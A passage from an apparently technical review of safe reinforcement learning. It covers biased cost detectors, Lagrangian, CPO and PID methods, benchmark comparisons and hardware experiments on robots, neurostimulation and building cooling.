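MICE also relies on noise-free costs from the simulator, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. For noisy costs, they suggest storing states whose expected future cost is high, instead of every state with a recorded cost. That would reduce the influence of single false readings but would not correct for a detector that misses a fifth of harms. Because MICE adjusts β by comparing its estimates with recorded costs, it would move the estimate in the opening example towards 0.44.

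### Margins, robust estimates and audits

The simplest protection against a biased detector is a stricter limit. If engineers know that the detector misses a fifth of harms, they can lower the limit on reported cost from 0.5 to 0.4, and the agent in the two-action task settles at the correct policy. With the same limit, if the true miss rate is two fifths, the agent settles at a true cost of 0.67. If the detector misses nothing, the agent gives up a quarter of the achievable reward for no benefit. The stricter limit would also leave a baseline with a guaranteed cost of 0.4 no margin, so the safe exploration methods would have no room to start.

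When cost feedback has a constant bias, the safety margin must not shrink towards zero. FlexDOME's margin does, because the errors it has to cover also shrink towards zero. A constant bias eventually exceeds any such margin, and the violation then grows without end.

A more serious problem is that the miss rate may depend on what the agent does. Suppose the task has a third action, with a reward of 1 and a true cost of 0.9, that takes place where the detector can't observe it. Its reported cost is 0, so the agent will take it every time. Any positive limit on the reported cost would allow this action. Engineers who measured the miss rate under an earlier policy wouldn't have found the problem, because that policy never went there.

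Robust estimates instead assume that only a small share of readings is wrong. If that share is at most r, the true mean is at most r above the reported one, so the agent can add r to its pessimistic cost. The detector in the opening example gets 11% of readings wrong. The agent would never accept the unsafe policy with r = 0.11, but would accept it after about 26,500 runs with r = 0.05.

For numerical costs, people often discard extreme readings as probable errors. This helps if the extremes are sensor faults, but it is dangerous if they are real disasters. For the earlier policy with no collisions on 99 shifts and 200 on the remaining one, leaving out the highest 1% of shifts lowers the average cost from 2 to 0.

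The detector's bias need not be assumed, because an audit can estimate it by comparing the detector's readings with trusted labels on a random sample of runs. In the opening example, the trusted label is higher in 11% of runs, and adding this difference to 0.44 gives the true cost of 0.55. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the difference to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 audits. The sample has to include runs that the detector reported as harmless, since all the missed harms are there. If the detector never gives false alarms, auditing only those runs is enough, and the number of audits falls to about 330.

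The audit also has to continue for as long as the policy changes, because old labels give no information about places the agent has only just started visiting. If engineers audit a random 1% of runs and the agent discovers the third action, it will do harm in 100 runs on average before an audit catches one. Auditing more often shortens this delay proportionally but requires more labels.

Finally, the auditor must be able to see harms that the detector misses. If the detector is a camera that cannot see one aisle, and the auditor reviews footage from that camera, both will report no harm there. The engineers will then estimate the bias for that aisle as zero, and each further audit will make them more confident in this wrong estimate. SABRE similarly depends on its owner's labels being correct, since it treats every one as exact.

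## Simulation experiments with neural network agents

The confidence widths in the proofs shrink as N grows, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state-action pair. A robot with distance sensors practically never visits the same state twice, because its state is a list of perhaps 88 continuously varying numbers. N is then 1 for each pair the robot has visited and 0 for all others, so the bounds give no information.

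Neural networks avoid this problem by generalising. A network takes the numbers that describe the state and outputs action probabilities or a prediction of future cost. Training it on one state also changes its output for similar states, which makes large tasks learnable. But no one can calculate how wrong the network may be about a state it has not seen, so researchers run the agent and measure how much harm it does.

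An alternative is to simplify the task until bounds are available again. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) did this for a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards. Its algorithm took no unsafe actions while learning, whereas three neural network methods took some. But it divided the area into a 50 × 50 grid and relied on hand-chosen features.

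### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks with safety constraints, in 2019. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, appeared in 2023 and is now the usual benchmark. In the navigation tasks, a small robot has to reach a goal, push a box, press buttons or drive in circles. The Point robot turns and moves forwards or backwards, while the Car robot has two separately driven wheels. In the velocity tasks, simulated bodies such as Ant, Hopper and Swimmer earn reward for moving forwards.

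An agent incurs a cost when it touches or displaces a hazard, leaves a safe area or exceeds a speed limit. The cost is typically 1 for each step with a violation, and the usual limit is 25 per episode. With 1,000 steps per episode, an agent can commit violations in 2.5% of steps and still count as safe. Near misses add no cost, so most steps in the navigation tasks give the agent little information about danger.

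Published results often describe only the end of training. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) reports averages over the last 5% of training. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) explicitly excludes safe exploration, on the assumption that training takes place where violations do no damage. A low cost in such results is evidence about the final policy and doesn't show how much harm the agent did before reaching it.

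### PPO-Lagrangian

The most common baseline adds a Lagrange multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method for training neural network policies. PPO relies on the *advantage* of an action, which is the extra reward the agent can expect from taking that action now instead of following its usual policy. PPO-Lagrangian uses a second advantage for cost. In each *epoch*, it does the following:

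1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Use two further networks, which predict future reward and future cost, to estimate the advantages Aᵣ and A_c of every action taken.
3. Combine them into A = Aᵣ − λA_c.
4. Adjust the policy network in many small steps, making actions with positive A more likely and actions with negative A less likely. Ignore any further gain from an action once its probability has moved by about 20% in the favourable direction.
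5. Add η times the batch's average excess cost to λ, and cut the result off at 0.

The last step is the basic multiplier update, with a noisy measurement in place of the true expected cost. Wagner and colleagues use 20,000 steps per epoch, or about 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 20, the average has a standard error of about 4.5. A policy exactly at the limit of 25 can then easily have a measured average cost of 20 or 30. Step 2 adds further error, since Gao and colleagues found that learned cost estimates tend to be too low.

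According to Spoor and colleagues, the 2019 Safety Gym study found that simple Lagrangian methods performed competitively. A later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), rated them the safest group overall. Methods related to Constrained Policy Optimization kept more of the reward but were less safe, particularly on robots with many joints.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no multiplier that carries over from one epoch to the next. It looks for the best small change to the policy that also meets the limit. Let Δ be the change in the network's parameters, Gᵣ and G_c the slopes of expected reward and cost with respect to those parameters, and g the current excess cost. CPO then solves

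maximise Gᵣ·Δ, subject to g + G_c·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ Δ·FΔ ≤ D.

The matrix F measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the action probabilities. The second condition therefore keeps the new policy close to the old one, within a *trust region* of size D, where the straight-line approximations are reasonably accurate. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO takes the step that lowers cost most, regardless of reward. Finally, CPO checks the step against the recorded data and shortens it if it goes too far.

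In the two-action task, suppose the agent takes the risky action with probability 0.9, so its expected cost is 0.82, above the limit of 0.5. With D = 0.01, the first update can lower that probability by only about 0.04. CPO needs six of these recovery steps, and the seventh update reaches the best safe policy at 0.5. CPO then stays there, whereas the plain primal-dual method would keep circling that point.

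The example assumes exact costs. If the agent's cost estimates are 0.05 too low, CPO settles at a probability of 0.5625 and breaks the limit in every episode. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) states that CPO ensures each policy update is safe, but this describes an idealised version. CPO's worst-case bound on the violation after an update is even looser than the one for MICE, so for these tasks it excludes almost no level of violation.

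### A controller for the multiplier

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treated the swings of the multiplier as a problem in control engineering. The plain update adds up past excess costs, which engineers call integral control. It keeps raising λ for as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. Their PID controller adds a proportional and a derivative term. As Spoor and colleagues write it, the multiplier after epoch k is

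λ = max{ 0, K_P gₖ + K_I Iₖ + K_D Rₖ },

where

- gₖ is the current excess cost,
- Iₖ is the running total of excess costs, never allowed below zero,
- Rₖ is the rise in cost since the previous epoch, or zero if the cost fell.

Each of the three constants K, called gains, sets the weight of one term. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as the cost falls. The derivative term raises the penalty earlier, when the cost starts to rise.

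In the two-action task, with K_I and the policy's step size both at 0.1, adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 makes small swings halve about every 95 episodes. The regularised method of Müller and colleagues damps them at a similar speed but settles above the limit. The PID controller settles exactly at the limit, because the proportional and derivative terms vanish there and the running total alone holds λ at 1.25. However, adding the proportional term makes the controller more sensitive to noise, since an error in the measured cost now feeds directly into the multiplier.

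Stooke and colleagues reported a new state of the art on Safety Gym with the PID controller. Two years later, *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the controller and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, the average cost per episode during training was 13.7 with the controller, 16.7 with the plain multiplier and 16.8 with CPO, compared with 19.9 for an agent trained without a limit. Some episodes were much worse than these averages. One in a hundred had a cost of at least 83 with the controller, and at least 64 with the plain multiplier.

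### The three methods at the same limit

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared twelve methods under a cost limit of 25. The table gives the average reward and cost over the last 100 epochs for seven of the nine tasks. The averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results from five training runs.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: reward, cost | CPO: reward, cost | PID: reward, cost |
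|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134, 24.3 | 3,056, 19.6 | 3,190, 25.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,415, 25.5 | 6,213, 18.3 | 6,417, 26.4 |
| Hopper | 607, 22.6 | 1,639, 28.1 | 1,579, 21.4 |
| Car Button | 0.5, 25.8 | 0.9, 33.3 | −1.4, 32.7 |
| Car Goal | 27.7, 26.8 | 26.7, 27.4 | 6.2, 24.6 |
| Point Button | 9.1, 24.1 | 7.0, 25.0 | 1.4, 24.0 |
| Point Goal | 21.8, 22.0 | 22.6, 26.9 | 6.4, 25.1 |

None of the three meets the limit in every task. Many of the violations are small compared with the variation between runs, but CPO's cost of 33.3 on Car Button is a third over the limit. The PID controller does well in the velocity tasks but poorly in navigation, where it loses most of the reward at about the same cost.

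Belouadah and colleagues also counted unsafe epochs during training and measured how many epochs passed, on average, before the cost returned to the limit. Their measure of how often violations occur starts after 30% of training, so it misses the early phase, when an agent has learned the least. The next table includes their own method, CSPO.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: unsafe epochs, recovery time | PID: unsafe epochs, recovery time | CSPO: unsafe epochs, recovery time |
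|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 112, 7.1 | 144, 6.5 | 66, 3.1 |
| Point Button | 83, 5.1 | 125, 5.0 | 104, 3.7 |
| Car Goal | 141, 7.2 | 148, 6.1 | 117, 4.2 |
| Ant | 122, 14.0 | 135, 8.9 | 123, 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 110, 26.3 | 118, 9.3 | 40, 8.2 |
| Hopper | 83, 20.7 | 114, 9.5 | 13, 2.3 |

During training on Ant, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit in 122 epochs and took 14 epochs on average to recover, although its final cost of 24.3 looks safe. Theory predicts this pattern for multiplier methods, and the result shows that cost also oscillates in tasks that weren't designed to make it do so. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) likewise reports frequent oscillation in multiplier methods that reuse data from earlier policies.

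The PID controller shortened the unsafe stretches in seven of the nine tasks, as expected from damping, but it also increased the number of unsafe epochs in seven of the nine. Both can happen because a policy held close to the limit will be slightly above it about half the time, and an epoch that exceeds the limit by 0.1 counts the same as one that exceeds it by 50. A sum of positive violations would distinguish the two, but the comparison does not include one.

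CSPO keeps the plain multiplier and adds a correction whenever the cost is over the limit. The policy update then uses

λ + k g / (‖G_c‖² + ε)

in place of λ, where k is between 0 and 1 and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This works like a proportional term whose gain adapts to the task. Where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, ‖G_c‖ is large and the correction is gentle. Where the cost hardly responds, the correction is stronger.

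CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian in all nine tasks, but it had more unsafe epochs on Point Button. On HalfCheetah, CSPO and the PID controller both ended within the limit, but CSPO's reward was 2,008 and the PID controller's was 2,798. Belouadah and colleagues set k to 0.85 for velocity tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks. An engineer with a new task would have to choose k or use their automatic rule, which gave similar safety but did not consistently improve the reward.

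### How much depends on the multiplier's settings

Spoor and colleagues looked for the optimal multiplier by training agents on eight tasks with the multiplier fixed at each of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per value on each task. They plotted reward against cost for each task. The slope of the curve, which in theory is the optimal multiplier, differed widely between tasks and between cost limits within a task.

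Other experiments support this. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for the largest fixed multiplier that kept more than 75% of the reward earned without a penalty. Among the values tested, this was 1 in the DarkRoom task, 10 in Car Goal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in Point Goal and Ant.

Spoor and colleagues then compared the plain multiplier update with a PID controller at two limits. The table shows the average final cost on the four navigation tasks.

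| Task | Plain, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Plain, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 9.6 | 4.1 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Point Goal | 9.1 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 30.8 |
| Point Button | 7.8 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 24.9 |
| Point Push | 8.9 | 10.7 | 25.4 | 20.4 |

With a limit of 10, the plain update met the limit in all four tasks and the PID controller met it in one. With a limit of 25, the plain update met it in one task and the PID controller in three. Researchers who tested only one of these limits could have concluded that either method was safer, depending on which limit they chose.

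The gains probably explain much of this. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, so their controller reacts very slowly: an excess cost of 20 adds only 0.002 to λ through the proportional term and another 0.002 per update through the running total. On Point Goal with a limit of 25, it ended with a reward of 24.7 and a cost of 30.8, whereas the PID controller in Belouadah and colleagues' comparison had a reward of 6.4 and a cost of 25.1. The plain method scored about the same in both studies. Results for "PID Lagrangian" are therefore hard to interpret without the gains.

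The plain update has fewer settings, but they also affect the results. Belouadah and colleagues varied the multiplier's starting value and its learning rate, the step size η, for PPO-Lagrangian and CSPO. With PPO-Lagrangian, a high starting value often produced an overcautious policy, while a low one could lead to long violations or swings in cost. Changing the learning rate affected the size of the swings. CSPO reached similar final results from starting values between 0.001 and 0.05, but with 0.1 it stayed too cautious and left part of the cost allowance unused. They present these results as learning curves without totals, and they had an interest in showing that CSPO, their own method, was more robust. Still, the pattern for PPO-Lagrangian is to be expected, since the multiplier takes time to correct a bad starting value and the agent acts on the wrong weight on cost until it does.

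### A permitted cost of zero

A limit of 25 makes little sense if each unit of cost is a collision with a person. Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero, which causes problems for both kinds of method. No policy can have a negative cost, so there is no Slater margin to keep the multiplier bounded. Every unsafe episode raises the multiplier and no episode lowers it, so the final policy depends heavily on the starting value.

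CPO has a different problem when, for example, a robot is outside a room that contains the only reward and a hazard it could learn to avoid. As long as the robot has any chance of touching the hazard, the expected cost is above zero and CPO stays in recovery mode. The robot can lower that cost by entering the room less often, but never by entering it more often. Wagner and colleagues prove that in such a task CPO never raises the probability of entering, even after the robot has become good at avoiding the hazard.

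Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region. This share is called the *safety bias*, and they set it to 0.75 throughout. In each epoch, SB-TRPO does the following:

1. Compute the step that raises reward most within the trust region, and the step that lowers cost most.
2. Mix the two, giving the cost step just enough weight to achieve the required share of the reduction.
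3. Shorten the mixed step until it stays within the trust region and does not raise the estimated cost.

Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 2 and the cost step would lower it by 4. With a safety bias of 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 0.75 × 4 = 3. Weighting the reward step by 1/6 and the cost step by 5/6 achieves this, because 2/6 − 20/6 = −3. With a safety bias of 1, the idealised update becomes essentially CPO's.

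Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite tasks with exact calculations, the idealised update converges to the lowest achievable cost. If the safety bias is below 1, it also converges to the highest reward among policies with that cost. The neural network version has a weaker guarantee. If the gradients are exact and the step is small enough, an update lowers the cost whenever the cost can still fall locally.

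SB-TRPO was tested against ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The tests used the hardest level of the navigation tasks, 20 million steps and five runs. The other methods had a cost limit of zero. The table gives the average reward, counting any episode with a violation as 0, and the share of episodes with no violation.

| Task | SB-TRPO: reward, safe share | PPO-Lagrangian: reward, safe share | CPO: reward, safe share | PID: reward, safe share |
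|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5, 99% | 7.5, 86% | 0.96, 99% | 0.96, 91% |
| Point Push | 0.33, 79% | −0.29, 59% | −1.2, 77% | −2.7, 79% |
| Car Push | 0.38, 71% | −0.13, 65% | −1.3, 93% | −0.71, 72% |
| Point Goal | 1.6, 68% | 1.3, 47% | −1.3, 86% | −1.8, 81% |
| Car Goal | 1.4, 66% | 1.2, 45% | −0.73, 82% | −0.59, 69% |
| Hopper | 860, 100% | 510, 58% | 880, 100% | 860, 84% |
| Swimmer | 48, 98% | 18, 57% | −3.8, 99% | −0.33, 95% |

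CPO was often safer than SB-TRPO because it hardly attempted the task. In videos of Car Goal, the robot trained with CPO avoided the part of the area where it could earn any reward. SB-TRPO earned a positive reward on every task, and among these four methods it had the best combination of reward and safety on most tasks. Some of the other methods did better on particular tasks. On Swimmer, for example, a penalty method called P3O earned a reward of 94, with 88% of episodes safe.

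SB-TRPO did not come close to zero cost on the harder tasks. On Point Goal, about one episode in three had a violation and the average cost was 18, which is below the conventional limit of 25 but does not satisfy a hard constraint. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the other methods, whose designers mostly had positive limits in mind. Raising the limit to 15 helped some of them earn more reward, but the agents also incurred the costs that the higher limit allowed. On Car Circle, CPO's reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, while its share of safe episodes fell from 99% to 54%. On Swimmer, almost all of CPO's episodes had a violation at the higher limit. The measure penalises an agent for costs that the limit allowed, but the result also shows that a positive limit gives an individual episode little protection.

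Wagner and colleagues also tested SB-TRPO with networks that predict future reward and cost. The main version instead uses the totals recorded in each episode. With the networks added, the share of safe episodes on Car Goal fell from 66% to 40%, although the reward rose. Low estimates of cost, like those Gao and colleagues measured, might partly explain the drop in safety, but the experiment did not test this. Raising the safety bias to 0.8 recovered most of the lost safety.

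### Blocking forbidden actions

An agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian has to take harmful actions to discover that they are harmful. If the designers can state in advance what makes an action unacceptable, the agent can exclude such actions, a technique called *action masking*. This is difficult when the agent receives only an image, because the rules refer to facts such as "this square already contains a 3".

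Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to describe states in terms that written rules can be applied to. The rules in their method, NSAM, specify which state descriptions are possible and what must be true before each action is allowed. At each step, NSAM finds the most likely description that obeys the rules and checks every action against it. It then sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. After the step, NSAM receives a label for whether the action led to a broken rule, and uses these labels to improve its state descriptions.

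Han and colleagues tested NSAM on 16 tasks: Sudoku with and without images, placing chess queens so that none attacks another, and colouring the nodes of a graph. They recorded the share of training episodes with at least one forbidden action. For PPO-Lagrangian, this share was at least 99.9% in 14 of the 16 tasks. It ranged from 5.9% to 98.2% for PLPG, an existing masking method that learns to make unsafe actions less likely instead of ruling them out, and from 0.1% to 6.1% for NSAM. Most of NSAM's violations came early in training, before it could recognise the states reliably.

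These figures are unusually direct evidence about harm during training, but the measure is strict because a single violation counts against the whole episode. If an agent makes 25 moves and each has a 1% chance of breaking a rule, 22% of its episodes contain a violation. The comparison also measures the value of the rules more than the quality of the algorithms, because PPO-Lagrangian received a signal of 1 for each forbidden action and had to learn the pattern from those signals. In one test, Han and colleagues trained both agents on a single forbidden move. PPO-Lagrangian reduced the probability of only that move, while NSAM reduced the probability of four moves connected by the rules.

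This method suits puzzles because their rules are complete and exact. No one can write a similarly complete list of when a robot should not turn left. Han and colleagues leave handling unknown or incorrect rules to future work.

### What a measured result can establish

Most of these experiments use five or ten training runs per task, which is very few for a claim about safety. If all five runs stay within the limit, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of such runs would exceed it. With ten safe runs, the bound is 26%. Training hundreds of agents could lower the bound, but the result would still apply only to that task with those settings. For example, the PID controller of Spoor and colleagues met a limit of 25 on Point Button but, with the same gains, exceeded a limit of 10 by more than half.

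The cost signals are also more accurate than most that a real robot would have. The simulator tracks the positions of the robot and the hazards, so it never misses a contact or reports a false one, and the measured average is uncertain only because the number of episodes is limited. Belouadah and colleagues leave noisy and delayed costs to future work. They also warn that their correction may work less well when costs are rare or change abruptly, because the slope ‖G_c‖ is then hard to estimate.

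## Training on physical systems

When an agent trains on real equipment, a constraint violation can break a part or injure someone, and the sensors meant to record violations drift over time. Researchers usually run few trials and add a safeguard outside the learning algorithm, such as a trusted controller that can take over. Their results are hard to interpret because this safeguard may account for most of the safety.

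### Tuning a controller with SafeOpt

One way to keep the problem small is to keep an existing controller and tune only a few of its parameters. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, runs the controller with one setting of these parameters per trial and receives a noisy score. A setting is safe if its true score is at least some threshold J_min. There may be thousands of settings but time for only a few dozen trials, so SafeOpt must infer whether an untried setting is safe from the scores of similar settings it has tried. The earlier agent that raised its speed in small steps also inferred the safety of new speeds from those it had tried, but it knew that cost rose linearly with speed.

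SafeOpt assumes only that the score varies smoothly. It models the scores with a *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown scores as normally distributed, with correlations that fall as the settings move apart. After some trials, standard formulas give an expected score μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a) for every setting a. The standard deviation is small near the tried settings and large elsewhere.

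Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, adapted the algorithm to a flying robot. Their pessimistic score is μ(a) − 2σ(a) and their optimistic score is μ(a) + 2σ(a). Each trial has three steps:

1. List the settings whose pessimistic score is at least J_min.
2. From this list, keep the settings that could still turn out to be the best, and those whose measurement could add new settings to the list.
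3. Try the remaining setting with the largest σ(a), and update the estimates.

They took the correlation between two settings at distance r to be

(1 + √3 r/ℓ) · e^(−√3 r/ℓ),

where the length scale ℓ is the engineers' guess at how quickly the score changes. With their value of 0.05, the correlation is 0.95 at a distance of 0.01, 0.48 at 0.05 and 0.14 at 0.1. Suppose that the threshold equals the score expected before any trial, and that the first measurement is exact and lies two standard deviations above it. Settings up to 0.03 away then pass the test. If the measurement is only one standard deviation above the threshold, the distance shrinks to 0.016, and if it lies exactly at the threshold, no other setting passes. The starting setting therefore needs a margin, as the baseline policy does in the proofs, and a small margin slows exploration here too.

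In the experiment, a quadrotor had to move one metre sideways within five seconds. SafeOpt tuned two gains, which set how strongly the controller reacted to position error and to velocity. It chose among 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash, and began with gains that were stable but performed poorly. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that the safety threshold must be below the starting score, although their printed formula puts it slightly above. In 30 trials, SafeOpt found gains that gave a smooth, fast response, and no trial scored below the threshold. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which has no safety test, would have started with gains that make the quadrotor unstable.

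Most of the safety along this one direction came from the learning rule. Separate controllers held the other directions and the heading, and overhead cameras measured the position with little noise. The guarantee also depends on the length scale. If the true score changed more abruptly than the engineers assumed, the pessimistic scores near a dangerous setting would be too high.

### Spinal stimulation

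Doctors can treat some spinal cord injuries by stimulating the cord electrically, but they have to find a suitable pattern for each patient. In related treatments, slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and sensitivity differs between patients, according to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*. In that paper's simulations, standard optimization methods tried settings at the edges of the permitted range too often.

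*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, a variant of SafeOpt. StageOpt first uses its trials only to enlarge the safe set, then looks for the most effective setting within it. In the first stage, doctors need to ask the patient only about comfort. StageOpt also requires a bound L on how fast safety can change. If a tested pattern has a pessimistic safety score l, an untested pattern at distance D counts as safe only if l − L·D is still above the threshold.

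The clinical test involved one patient and 564 trials over ten weeks, with no unsafe patterns. Sui and colleagues report that StageOpt explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better pattern. StageOpt had to start from patterns already known to be safe. It also can't cross an unsafe region to reach a better pattern, so its guarantee covers only the best pattern it can reach by safe steps.

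### Learning to walk

A walking robot must receive new motor commands many times a second, so it needs a full policy. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained a four-legged robot from scratch in two hours, without simulation. People had to intervene hundreds of times, and the paper left safety to future work.

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) used a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a limit on the body's tilt of 15 degrees forwards or backwards and 30 degrees sideways. The robot, a 7-kilogram Minitaur, learned to walk forwards and backwards on flat ground in an hour and a half. Two of three training runs needed no human help, and the third needed two resets after the robot got stuck in a corner. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on doormats, with 20 to 30 manual resets on these surfaces.

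A run with no manual resets may still include many falls, because a hand-built controller stood the robot up again whenever it fell. Ha and colleagues counted falls only in simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times with the multiplier and over 100 times without a safety term. A well-chosen fixed penalty led to fewer falls than the multiplier, but finding it would take repeated training runs, which are impractical on a real robot.

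The small number of resets was also only partly due to the multiplier. The training program helped by always choosing the walking direction that led back towards the centre of the area, and Ha and colleagues attribute the extra resets on the mattress and doormats largely to the smaller space. The learning rule made falls rarer, and the robot could tolerate the remaining ones because it was light and could get up by itself.

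### A backup controller for falls

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent falls with a backup controller that takes over from the learning policy when the robot enters a *trigger set* of states close to a fall. For their 12.7-kilogram Unitree A1 robot, these were states with a body height outside 0.2 to 0.3 metres, a tilt of more than about 15 degrees, or fast sideways or rolling motion. The agent loses one unit of reward for every step under backup control, so it learns to stay out of the trigger set.

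| Task | Training on the robot | Falls | Steps under backup control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-saving walk | 45 minutes | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% at the end |
| Walk with feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% during the first update |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end |

In the first task, the agent learned to act so that it rarely needed the backup controller. In the balancing task, the backup was still in control for two thirds of the steps at the end, even though the policy had already trained in simulation, so the low number of falls is mainly evidence of how well the backup controller works.

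Yang and colleagues also designed a look-ahead test, which returns control to the learner only if a simple physical model predicts no new trigger within a set time. In simulation, looking 20 steps ahead instead of not at all reduced falls from 551 to 204, but the backup acted almost twice as often. The robot's computer was too slow for this test, so in the hardware runs the backup kept control for one second. Safety on the real robot therefore came from the trigger set and the backup, both tuned beforehand by the engineers. They adjusted the trigger set on the robot itself while it followed a random policy, so any falls during that stage came before the runs in the table.

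### Policies trained in simulation

Another way to avoid dangerous trials is to finish learning before the robot moves. In *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks entirely in simulation and tested them on a model car and a small aircraft. On these vehicles, a predictive controller samples about a thousand possible paths over roughly the next second. It uses these paths to bound the probability of breaking a safety limit, and the trained networks to estimate which paths lead towards the goal.

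The car drove through 20 random arrangements of obstacles. The learned policy alone broke the safety limit in three. The combined system never broke it but got stuck once. Polevoy and colleagues repeated the test with networks trained for a car with the wrong wheelbase. This time the learned policy broke the limit in six arrangements. The combined system still never broke it but got stuck in four.

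The aircraft flew in ten arrangements. Its learned policy had succeeded in 81% of simulated flights but in only four of the ten real ones, while the combined system succeeded in eight. Noise in the depth camera caused a sudden jump in the estimated risk during one flight.

These trials tested an already trained system on hardware, and it did no learning there. They are useful evidence about transfer because the drop from 81% to 40% shows that a good result in simulation may guarantee little on hardware. The improvement in safety came from the predictive controller, whose statistical guarantee covers only about the next second.

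### Cooling buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes the longest of these hardware experiments. An agent called BCOOLER was tested on the cooling plants of a university campus and a commercial building for three months each, alternating daily with the existing rule-based controller. It made a decision every five minutes, or roughly 13,000 per site.

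BCOOLER had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, such as temperatures and flow rates. At each step it generates up to 100,000 actions that satisfy the action limits. Several neural networks then predict the highest or lowest value that each reading will reach. BCOOLER keeps an action only if

mean prediction + k × spread of the predictions ≤ limit,

and, apart from occasional exploration, takes the remaining action with the lowest pessimistic estimate of energy use. This resembles the pessimistic tests in the proofs, but the spread among neural networks is not a confidence bound with a known failure probability. All the networks may make the same mistake.

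The agent, BCOOLER, used 9% less energy than the rule-based controller at one site and 13% less at the other. It met the limits on sensor readings "most of the time", about as often as the rule-based controller did. It could guarantee only the action limits, which it could check in advance.

Several other safeguards protected the plant. The building's own control system checked each action and could change it before passing it on, or return control to the existing controller. Hand-written rules set the number of chillers to run, since a wrong choice could affect cooling for two hours. Engineers examined the agent's decisions, corrected faulty sensor data and rewrote limits that left the agent with no permitted action.

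The rule-based controller had taken nearly the same actions throughout its years of safe operation, so networks trained on its records learned to ignore the actions. Luo and colleagues solved this partly by discarding those records and training only on the agent's own data, although there was only a tenth as much of it. OptPess-LP has a similar problem in theory while it runs only the baseline.

Evidence from data centres is harder to assess. Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one that cools Google's data centres, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report that an agent trained on recorded data achieved energy savings of 14–21% in a working data centre, but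 this figure does not measure how often the servers overheated.

Engineers in this field also correct actions after the agent has chosen them. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes replacing an unsafe action with the nearest permitted one and testing each policy on a detailed simulation of the data centre before using it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reports that an agent that combined such corrections with imitation of an existing controller had far fewer temperature violations than one that received only penalties. These corrections depend on an accurate list of permitted actions.

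### How this compares with a baseline policy

The engineers in these experiments supplied more than the baseline policy and cost bound that the proofs require.

| System | Supplied before learning | Main source of safety during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Stable gains, length scale, controllers for the other directions | Learning rule |
| Spinal stimulation | Safe patterns, bound on how fast safety changes | Learning rule |
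| Minitaur | Stand-up controller, choice of walking directions | Multiplier, and a robot that could survive falls |
| Unitree A1 | Backup controller, trigger set, low-level leg control | Backup controller |
| Cooling plants | Rule-based controller, 83 limits, hand-written rules | Filter on actions and the building's own checks |

A backup controller has to meet a stronger requirement than a baseline, because the baseline only has to be safe when it runs from the start of an episode, while the backup must recover from any state the learner has put the robot in. A policy that walks well may not be able to save a robot that is already tipping over. But a backup can interrupt a bad episode, which the mixing methods cannot do. If the warehouse robot could switch to a reliable backup after its first collision, an untested policy would no longer cause 200 collisions in one shift.

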